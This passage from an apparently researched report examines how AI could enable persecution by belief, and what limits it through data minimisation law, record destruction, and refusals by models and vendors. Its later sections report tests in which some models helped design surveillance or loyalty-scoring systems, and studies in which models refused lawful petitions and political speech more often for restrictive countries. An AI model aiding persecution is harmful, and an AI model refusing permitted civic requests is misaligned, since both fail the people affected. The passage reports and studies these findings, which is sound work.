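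Evasion also harms the people who practise it. Changing SIM cards or hiding internet traffic can set off alerts in Geedge's Xinjiang system, so attempts to avoid notice can attract it. Many people who are not dissidents do the same things, which makes the alerts less precise. But a banned movement whose members no longer dare to phone each other or meet has lost much of its ability to organise, even if the police never identify most of them. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that fear of surveillance can make people obey well beyond a state's real ability to watch them, but they argue that this obedience is fragile because rulers who see only feigned loyalty cannot tell how angry people are. That is a reason to doubt that such regimes will last, but it does little to help the people they detain in the meantime.

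Iran counts against the idea that the limits of AI also limit repression. Cameras that detected women without headscarves did not stop women from defying the dress code, and in January 2026 millions of people joined the largest protests since 1979. The cameras could not contain protests on that scale, and the government used live ammunition instead. Anastasopoulos and Lian put the possible death toll at more than thirty thousand.

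They also distinguish predicting who will become an opponent from confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects, and they think AI does the latter reliably. Police who identify the people at a banned party's meeting therefore avoid much of the trouble with thresholds.

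## Collecting less: data minimisation and limits on inference

A classifier can only score people if someone holds data about them, and a face search can only identify people whose photographs are in a database. Data minimisation, the rule that organisations may collect and keep only the data they need for a stated purpose, reduces the data available to both. It has to happen early, usually before anyone has decided to use the data for persecution.

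### Four ways of holding less

An organisation can decline to ask for a sensitive fact, delete it early, store it apart from people's names, or forbid anyone to link it with other files. Each of these measures would have made a difference in a historical case, some much more than others.

If Rwanda's government had dropped ethnicity from identity cards at independence in 1962, the men at roadblocks during the 1994 genocide could not have sorted strangers by reading a document. The organisers would still have had the names of Tutsi unless the communes had also stopped listing residents by ethnicity.

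If the US Census Bureau had deleted names early, it could not have given the Secret Service the names of Japanese Americans in August 1943. The bureau needed names in 1940 to make sure it counted everyone once, but it could have cut them off the forms as it finished each area. Deleting names would not have stopped the army from using block counts on the West Coast.

The Afghan army and police payroll held the names, addresses and jobs of two people who had vouched for each recruit, although none of this was needed to pay the recruits. If the ministry had kept these details in a separate file outside the country, anyone who captured the payroll could still have looked for the recruits, but could not have found the people who vouched for them as easily.

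A ban on linking records would have done the least to protect Dutch Jews. The register of Jews stayed up to date because officials had linked it to the ordinary population register, and without that link its addresses would soon have been outdated. But the occupiers made the rules, so no Dutch law against linking the two would have bound them. Such a ban depends on someone willing to enforce it, whereas even a hostile successor cannot use a record that was never made or has been destroyed.

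### The German census judgment

The census West Germany planned for spring 1983 would have asked about religious affiliation, education, occupation and housing as well as names and addresses, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Decision on the constitutionality of the 1983 Census Act*. Citizens challenged the law, and the court suspended it on 13 April and struck down parts of it on 15 December. The government held a modified census in 1987, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Stop the census! Badge*.

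The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) established a right to "informational self-determination", under which people decide, in principle, who may know and use their personal data. The state may restrict this right only for an overriding public interest and through a clear law. The judges reasoned that computers can combine facts from many sources, so no personal fact is trivial now. They also thought that people who expect the state to record their attendance at a meeting may stay away.

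The Federal Constitutional Court let the government ask its census questions, including the one on religion, but objected to how the answers would be used. The law allowed municipalities to correct their population registers from the census forms and officials to pass individual data to other authorities. The court held that sharing census data for administrative purposes before anonymisation may violate the right to informational self-determination. It required confidentiality, anonymisation as early as possible and safeguards against deanonymisation. A translated passage in freiheitsfoo's *Informational Self-Determination* (2013) adds bans on transfer and duties to delete. The judgment therefore relies on deletion, separation and limits on linkage.

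### What the GDPR forbids

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets similar rules for companies and most public bodies. Under Article 5, an organisation must collect data for specified purposes and may not then use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary", and the organisation may not keep them in identifiable form for longer than it needs them.

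Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data, which include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It has ten exceptions. One lets parties, churches and unions keep files on their own members, so someone else could still obtain a lawful membership list and misuse it. Another covers data that people have "manifestly made public", such as an open declaration of support for a party. A third allows processing for a substantial public interest laid down in law.

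In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 also covers data from which someone can deduce sensitive information, even if it is not stated. The case concerned Lithuania's online publication of officials' declarations of private interests, which included their partners' names. Readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from those names.

In 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, the court extended this to records of visits to websites and apps. It added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct or the company was looking for it. The law firm Bird & Bird gives the example of a social media company that labels a user "interested in left-wing liberal politics" based on her profile, browsing and likes. The label is special category data even if she votes conservative. The law of persecution similarly covers people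 whom a perpetrator wrongly takes for members of a group.

In 2024 the court limited how much personal data companies can use for advertising, in a case that the Austrian privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems brought against Meta. Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, and the court held that this did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation. Rantos (2024) had advised the court on this question in *Opinion of Advocate General Rantos*. The court also held that data minimisation forbids a company to use all the data it has gathered about people for advertising without limiting it by time or type.

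Read literally, these rulings could cover nearly all personal data, since a language model can find a political signal in someone's choice of car. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) found that a social media platform's recommender system, which picks the posts people see, arranged users in an order that correlated at 0.887 with their left-right positions. Demographic traits could not explain the correlation, which arose as a side effect of predicting what users would like. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that this blurs the legal line between active and passive profiling. The court has not said how strong a signal must be before a record "reveals" an opinion, and much of Article 9's usefulness against attribute inference depends on the answer.

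### The US Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 is narrower, but it bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which include speech, religion, assembly and petition. The bar does not apply if a statute or the person expressly authorises the record, or if the record is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". Police agencies can exempt their files from many of the act's other duties, but not from this one. The act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, and it does not bind state or local police.

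The act's protection therefore depends on the law enforcement exception, and courts disagree about how long that exception covers a record. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the FBI need not destroy a record that was pertinent when it was made, even if it no longer is. In 2019 a federal appeals court in California held that the record must be pertinent to an ongoing law enforcement activity, and told the FBI to delete a memo about the operators of an anti-war website. Under the California ruling, the act limits how long agencies can keep records as well as which ones they can collect.

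Neither reading limits what counts as an authorised activity. Agencies could cite the 2025 memorandum on political violence, which lists opinions as "common threads" behind attacks, to argue that a record of those opinions is pertinent.

### The AI Act's bans

The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the penalties on 2 August 2025, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Two of the bans directly concern the steps of identifying and naming members of a group.

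Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to categorise individuals by race, religious or philosophical belief, political opinion, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a system that claims to deduce religion from faces or tattoos. The word "claims" is useful because it means the ban also covers programs that barely work, such as those that guess political views from photographs.

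Article 5(1)(e) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping (automated bulk collection) of images from the internet or CCTV.

The ban on biometric categorisation does not cover inference from text. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the definition excludes sorting people by their social media activity, or by clothes or accessories such as scarves or crosses. What someone writes does not count as biometric data, though the way they type can.

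| Practice | Do the two bans cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring religion from a face | Yes | Biometric categorisation by belief |
| Inferring religion from typing rhythm or gait | Yes | Both can be biometric data |
| Inferring party from someone's posts | No | Social media activity is not biometric data |
| Picking out people who wear a cross | No | Accessories do not count |
| Naming people in saved footage of a rally | No | This is identification, not categorisation |
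| Scraping every face on the web into a searchable database | Yes | Untargeted scraping |
| Scraping only the faces of a party's known members | Apparently not | Collection from a pre-defined group counts as targeted |
| Searching identity card photographs | No | They come from neither the internet nor CCTV |

Scraping data on a party's members is the most troubling case. The guidelines exempt targeted scraping with police work in mind, such as finding one criminal or the victims of traffickers. They also say that nobody may evade the ban by scraping one group after another until everyone is in the database, but a persecutor who wants only one group would not need to do that. The ban also does not cover older databases that nobody expands by scraping, although data protection law still applies to them.

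The ban on biometric categorisation has exceptions. One covers features that are merely ancillary to another commercial service, such as filters that let shoppers preview a product on their own face, an example from the European Commission's *Recital 16*. Another permits labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, for instance to check that training images represent every ethnic group.

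The legal text also exempts "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", which, read alone, might let police sort faces by presumed religion. The Commission interprets this exemption narrowly, giving examples such as sorting images by hair colour or matching marks on hands in child abuse cases. But its guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a police force could argue for the wider reading until a court rejects it.

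Other parts of Article 5 cover some text-based systems. One bans scoring people on their social behaviour, or on known or inferred traits, when the score leads to unjustified treatment or to harm in an unrelated setting. This ban would probably cover a reputation score like the one in Geedge's system if it decided who got a job. Another bans using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. It does not cover administrative offences, although EU courts apply their own test of what is criminal. Russian law classed Nikolay Glukhin's protest with the cardboard figure as an administrative offence. Neither ban stops an official from using a language model to infer an applicant's party and then reading the file in person.

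### The state of the law in late 2026

The first of two sets of EU amendments is already law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, added bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material, but did not extend the ban on biometric categorisation to text. It also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Biometric identification can count as high-risk, and Biometric Update's *EU publishes Digital Omnibus leaving AI Act future uncertain* reported a proposal to delay these rules from August 2026 to December 2027. So the safeguards will be delayed for searches of saved footage, which neither ban prohibits.

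The second set would change the GDPR, and lawmakers have not agreed on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that data need not count as personal merely because someone could use them to identify an individual. That would have exposed pseudonymous accounts just as AI agents were becoming able to unmask them. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change in February 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states also rejected it when they settled their position in October.

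That position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October, would let developers train AI on sensitive data subject to safeguards. An earlier draft, described in Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, excluded what people type into AI systems from this exception. The exclusion matters because people tell chatbots a great deal about their politics. The draft also required developers who could not remove sensitive data from a model to protect the data against any other use. The data protection authorities wanted the scope of the exception made clearer, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

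Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February. The privacy group noyb (*Ranking*) counted more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament. Articles 5 and 9 remain unchanged until the Council and Parliament agree.

Enforcement is uneven and falls much more heavily on companies than on the public bodies that could arrest people for their beliefs. Companies that break the AI Act's bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls supervision "highly fragmented and decentralized". Under the GDPR, a subsidiary of Microsoft received a record fine over sensitive data from the gay dating app Grindr, according to a 2026 headline on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler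 Omnibus*. Police forces have no turnover on which to base a fine, and both laws let each member state decide how far to fine its own public authorities.

### Whether inference restores the missing field

The most obvious objection is that leaving out a sensitive field no longer hides the information. In 1941 the Germans could not quickly work out Jewish ancestry from the Dutch municipal cards, but a model can now make a comparable inference, such as a person's political party from ordinary conversation, in seconds. If the other fields stay, leaving "religion" blank may protect very little.

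This objection holds when minimisation removes one field and keeps the surrounding data. It is weaker when minimisation removes whole files, because inference combines evidence from separate records.

Suppose that in the imaginary country where 2% of people belong to a banned movement, the police hold three files on everyone. A certain kind of donation multiplies the odds of membership by ten, certain phone contacts by five, and certain browsing by three. If the signs are unrelated, showing all three multiplies the odds by 150, from 1:49 to 150:49, which is a probability of 75%. If the bank had deleted its donation records, the odds would reach only 15:49, or 23%.

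With two equally large parties, the same deletion would lower the odds only from 150:1 to 15:1, and the probability from 99% to 94%. Minimisation therefore protects members of small groups better than supporters of a large opposition party, who are easy to classify from almost any data.

Collecting less also makes targeting people more work, because police without the bank's file need staff to buy the data, seize them or question people. Limits can apply inside a system too. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested ways of restricting the political information in a recommender and judged that its recommendations could stay relevant with these limits in place.

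The objection is still partly right. Minimisation cannot remove what people publish themselves, and Article 9 allows the use of beliefs they have openly declared. Lower accuracy can also do harm as well as good when a regime tolerates mistakes. The police in Xinjiang interned most of the people their platform flagged, and with worse data a force like that might detain as many people and misidentify more of them.

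### Rules that disappear in an emergency

Governments tend to lift these rules when people most need them. Congress suspended census confidentiality in 1942. The AI Act does not cover systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the GDPR leaves national security to the member states. Police in the EU work under a separate directive that lets them process special category data where strictly necessary. A new government can also repeal its predecessor's rules.

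Repealing a data minimisation law cannot bring back deleted records. A government that wants them has to collect them again, which takes time and warns people. In the Netherlands, the first deportation trains ran eighteen months after the order for Jews to register.

Rwanda is the better example because the genocide took only about a hundred days, too little time to register a population and issue new cards. The killers could use only the cards and lists that already existed, so the absence of those records would have mattered more than in the Netherlands.

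The reply works for data that was never collected or has already been destroyed. It does not work for purpose limitation or the German ban on passing census answers to other offices, because the records still exist and only a rule prevents their misuse. Lawmakers who worry more about a future government than about misuse by the present one should therefore prioritise short deletion deadlines over elaborate limits on sharing.

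### Counting people in order to protect them

Some minorities want the state to record their religion or ethnicity, because without that data nobody can prove that police stop one group far more often than another. Designers of AI systems have the same problem, since they cannot check for bias against a group without data on who belongs to it.

The EU's *Art. 4a AI Act* makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, allowing them to process special category data to detect and correct bias if no alternative, including synthetic data, would work. The July 2026 regulation extended this exception, under the same conditions, to organisations that use such systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, where strictly necessary. Its drafters gave the example of risk scores for public permits, which can exclude whole groups from public services. The conditions include limits on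 access and reuse, and deletion once the bias is corrected. Still, allowing more organisations to hold such data increases the number of places from which they could be taken.

Researchers can usually detect discrimination without a list of everyone. Suppose a minority of 200,000 people makes up 2% of the population, and an agency refuses 20% of applicants from the minority but 10% of other applicants. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 200 people from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about 200 members of the minority. It would expose one in a thousand of the group's members, and the researchers could drop the names before they analysed the answers.

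A sample that size can show that an agency discriminates nationwide, but it cannot show which of its forty offices does, or help an individual prove that an employer rejected them for their religion. The objection stands for those purposes, because somebody has to hold named data for a while. It is sensible to limit how long they keep the data and who else can get it.

### Destroying records in an emergency

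An organisation that must hold dangerous records can plan to destroy them. The usual method is to encrypt the database and keep the key somewhere else. Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including backups that staff cannot reach. The organisation can also split the key among, say, five people in different countries, so that any three can rebuild it. Soldiers who seize the servers and capture one keyholder then still cannot read the records unless two others cooperate.

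Plans to destroy sensitive data fail most often because copies survive. Burning the Amsterdam register could not destroy the central register of Jews in The Hague. In Afghanistan, a Pentagon engineer said that the Afghan biometric database had been erased, but the Taliban still seized American handheld scanners. Destroying an encryption key does not remove printouts, spreadsheets or files that other agencies have already decrypted.

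Timing is nearly as difficult. Soldiers will take an order to destroy the payroll as a sign that their government expects to lose, so officials will put it off. By the time the danger is certain, the people who know the system may have fled. Ministry staff in Kabul reportedly lost access to the army payroll a week before the city fell, so a plan that relied on them would have failed even if somebody had given the order.

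The law may also forbid destroying records. US agencies generally need the national archivist's approval to do so. A federal statute makes an exception in wartime, or when hostile action by a foreign power appears imminent, but only for records held outside the continental United States. Agencies therefore can't use it to protect a domestic database from a domestic government.

Destroying records can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Staff at the US embassy in Kabul destroyed papers before they left in August 2021, including passports that Afghans had handed in with visa applications. This kept the Taliban from using the passports to find their owners, but it also left the owners without passports they could use to get out. That same month Shabana Basij-Rasikh, who had founded a girls' boarding school in the city, burned her students' records to protect their families. She knew that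 losing the records might make it harder for the students to continue their schooling. In 2002 she had been one of many girls who had to take placement tests because the Taliban had burned girls' school records.

Keeping a copy abroad eases that problem. Since 2017 Estonia has had an agreement with Luxembourg to house a data embassy, a set of servers that hold backups of essential state records. Estonia controls the servers, which have protections like those of an embassy. If a foreign army approached, officials could wipe the machines at home and still know who owned which house and who was owed a pension. The arrangement is meant for outside threats and would not protect a minority from its own elected government, which would also control the copy in Luxembourg.

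## Refusals by AI models and the companies that sell them

To target people by belief or affiliation, a government that holds data on its population must turn the data into a list of people. If it uses a commercial AI model to do this, the company that sells the model can obstruct it in three ways. The company can train the model to refuse certain requests. It can publish a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with the model, and close the accounts of customers who break it. When it sells to a government, it can also write limits into the contract.

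| | Trained refusal | Usage policy | Government contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it restrains | Anyone using that version of the model | Customers with an account | The agency that signed, and its contractors |
| What enforces it | The model's training | Staff and software that look for misuse | A lawsuit, or the company ending the contract |
| Main weakness | Anyone who has the model's parameters can train it out | The company has to notice the misuse | The company may not see how the agency uses the model |

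### What the companies' rules forbid

The usage policies of two American companies, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), would prohibit much targeting by affiliation. Anthropic's 2025 policy forbids customers from tracking someone's location or communications without consent, or from inferring political opinions, religion or trade union membership from biometric data. OpenAI's October 2025 policy also covers inference from text, because it forbids classifying people by their behaviour or personal traits, including by "inferring sensitive attributes". An agency that used ChatGPT to guess people's political parties from their posts would break that rule.

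The companies also publish documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, directs the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ruled out "persecution or mass surveillance" as uses of the company's models. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to what people intend, within boundaries that the company sets. A model that follows its users' intentions more closely is more useful to honest users, but the people whom other users might harm then depend on those boundaries for protection.

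GPT-4o sorted Reddit users into Republicans and Democrats when Lee and colleagues asked it to. A ban on this kind of inference therefore works only if the model refuses such requests or somebody at OpenAI notices them and enforces the ban.

### Why refusal might matter

Persecution has usually needed many people to copy files, draw up lists and make arrests, and any of them could refuse, work slowly or warn the victims. René Carmille's statistical service took three years to produce one table of anonymous totals from the French registration of Jews. After the fire at Amsterdam's population register, officials slipped false entries into it. If a model can do the clerical work, a government no longer needs the clerks' cooperation. Anthropic makes this argument in its constitution, comparing Claude's refusals to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters.

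The historical evidence gives the argument only moderate support. Tammes found no Dutch municipality that had sabotaged the registration of Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson concluded that officials helped mostly out of career opportunism and professional zeal.

Even a few unwilling people can matter. Suppose that 100 clerks work on a list of a banned party's members, and that each has a 5% chance of warning somebody on it. If the clerks decide independently, the chance that nobody gives a warning is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Real clerks influence and frighten one another, so the chance of no warning would be higher. A model that does the same work warns nobody. But a company's decision about a model applies to every copy it runs. If the company trains the model to refuse such work reliably, it stops the whole job, which reluctant clerks seldom managed.

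Arrests still require people, and *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that "seeing is not enforcing" because the people who carry out a regime's orders can shirk, defect or disobey. This limits what AI can do for a dictator, but it protects few people where the police are willing. In Xinjiang, officials interned or detained most of the people the policing platform flagged, and their checks cleared very few.

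### How often models refuse

In March 2026, Hall tested five leading models for *The Dictatorship Eval*, using requests drawn from 138 scenarios based on historical authoritarian methods, such as building a mass surveillance system or finding a company's critics in its user data. Other language models scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as resistance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. xAI's Grok 4 complied with half of the direct requests, and DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, with nearly 80%.

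GPT-5.4 refused to build a system that would use face recognition to identify protest organisers. DeepSeek designed a "Civic Responsibility Score" that would reward citizens for sharing government content and penalise them for joining unauthorised protests. But all five models almost always helped when the request looked like routine programming on a larger system built for repression.

ChatGPT did much worse in a second test. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested the free web version between March and May 2026 and read every answer by hand. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests (60%). It helped with six of the seven requests about physical infrastructure, such as camera networks, but with only two of the seven about automated monitoring with little human review. Some answers were mixed. In one, ChatGPT first refused to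 help identify or suppress dissidents, then outlined how a government would do it.

The two results are compatible. Hall's direct requests made their authoritarian purpose plain, while some of Hussain's could have come from a city's transport department. The two tests may also have used different models, since OpenAI does not disclose which one the free website uses. Hussain chose the requests to show what kinds of help ChatGPT gives and warns that the 60% figure describes only that set. So neither test can show how often a model would refuse a real police force.

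Refusals can also hurt the people that repression threatens. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the location in each request, setting it in Beijing or Shanghai, in Washington or Atlanta, or in one of two invented towns. Models made by Chinese companies refused substantially more often when the activity was in China. These models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the organising supported the government.

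This matches what researchers have found about Chinese censors, who tolerate some criticism but act against anything that could bring people together. Liu and colleagues can't tell whether regulation, training data or company caution caused the pattern. Both their test and Hall's included DeepSeek models. If both results hold for the same version, that version would often help an official score citizens for loyalty while refusing to help a citizen in Shanghai start a petition.

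Models from outside China have this problem too. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested ten commercial models with requests for material critical of governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech rules and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones. A high refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a model protects dissidents. A more useful measure would be whether the model refuses to help police target people for their beliefs or affiliations while still helping people petition their government.

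### Closed accounts

In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, apparently run from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a social media monitoring tool and write sales material for it. The users claimed the tool found human rights protests abroad and sent reports on them to the Chinese authorities. They also asked ChatGPT to analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests, according to Hussain's account of OpenAI's report.

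OpenAI described another case that October. A user with apparent links to a Chinese government body had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and give early warning of Uyghurs' movements. Such a system would target people by ethnicity, because it would bring travellers to the attention of the police for being Uyghur.

OpenAI's account bans took away a coding and writing assistant, but the banned users kept their monitoring tools. The New York Times reported in February 2025 that the first tool appeared to run on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, which OpenAI cannot switch off. Publishing the cases may have achieved more than closing the accounts, because it alerted Uyghur activists abroad that somebody was collecting their protest announcements.

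### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language news site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Intelligence sources told the reporters that the army had used the recordings to research bombing targets in Gaza and to find grounds for detaining people in the West Bank.

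On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

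Microsoft acted because journalists had found out what the customer was doing. Smith said that the company had examined its own business records and had not looked at the customer's files. That respects customers' privacy, but a company that never looks at customers' files will seldom discover that a customer is breaking its rules. However, a company that stores and reads what people type to its models in order to catch persecutors ends up with a record of its users' political opinions, which a government could demand.

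### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of documents obtained through a lawsuit.

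The Pentagon was already using a national security version of Claude under looser rules than ordinary customers have. The rules allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, among other uses, but prohibited two: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

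The surveillance limit would stop only some targeting by affiliation. It would cover searching everyone's records for signs of a belief, which is where AI adds most to older methods. It might not cover close monitoring of a few hundred activists, since that is hardly "mass" surveillance, and it would not protect people who are not Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address".

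The Pentagon thought that a supplier should have no say over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told it at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. An officer could hardly wait for a company's permission during an operation. Michael also wrote that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" made by a company that had turned hostile, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

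On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. He acknowledged that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

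The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Congress created that label for the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system.

### Two courts, two answers

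Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C., on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two different laws. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case on 27 August (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The designation also went beyond what the statute allows.

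By then the government had dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with its stated fears. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and on 4 March Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

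Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier, so the ruling did not give Anthropic a right to its contract. EFF (2026), a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, notes that Lin did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are protected speech. The ruling therefore gives clearer protection to a company that criticises the government than to one that quietly refuses a job.

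On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one against Anthropic in a case about a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk under that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao had hinted at their reasons at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that they suggested AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor might be enough.

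Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026), she would apply the law only to suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data or otherwise manipulate it. She considered a contractor that openly enforces its own terms to be different.

Every large language model is unpredictable, so unpredictability cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in particular. The remaining explanation is distrust, which arose partly because Anthropic would not give up its limits. On the majority's reading, other suppliers have reason to fear that they will be excluded from the supply chain if they hold to a limit. The trade group CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain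 risk and leaves contractors uncertain. In the majority's favour, judges are badly placed to assess military risks. When the same court refused in April to suspend the designation, it pointed out that the country was in an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

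### The replacement vendor

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Trump banned Anthropic. Google and xAI followed. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said that by September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. Anthropic's refusal therefore disrupted the Pentagon's work for about seven months. A delay of that length is a small obstacle for an agency that can plan ahead, but it is longer than the Rwandan genocide lasted.

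OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three company prohibitions: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract nonetheless allows "all lawful purposes". After criticism, OpenAI added a clause on 2 March that forbids the intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate contract.

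OpenAI's terms are in one way stronger than Anthropic's were, because OpenAI runs the models on its own cloud system with its own safety software, and some of its staff have security clearance, so it has a chance of noticing a violation. The added clause also covers the deliberate tracking of individual Americans, not just "mass" surveillance. But it begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws" and covers only intentional surveillance, so government lawyers could argue that some surveillance is still allowed. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws as they stood when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits.

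Outsiders can't check much of this. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the February contract released to The Intercept. The contract also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military commands.

Another of the released documents shows that the Pentagon wanted special OpenAI models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final version but later withdrew the confirmation. The request for the documents covered only signed contracts, and nothing on this one marks it as a draft. However, both parties now deny agreeing to the clause, and nobody has produced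 a signed version that contains it.

Whichever account is right, the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals, and some of its reasons may be ordinary. In 2025 the CDC, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with it to fix this. A model that won't discuss pathogens is of little use to people fighting epidemics. But a company that trains a model to refuse some requests can also relax those refusals for a particular customer, so they depend on how well the company resists pressure.

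### NSPM-11

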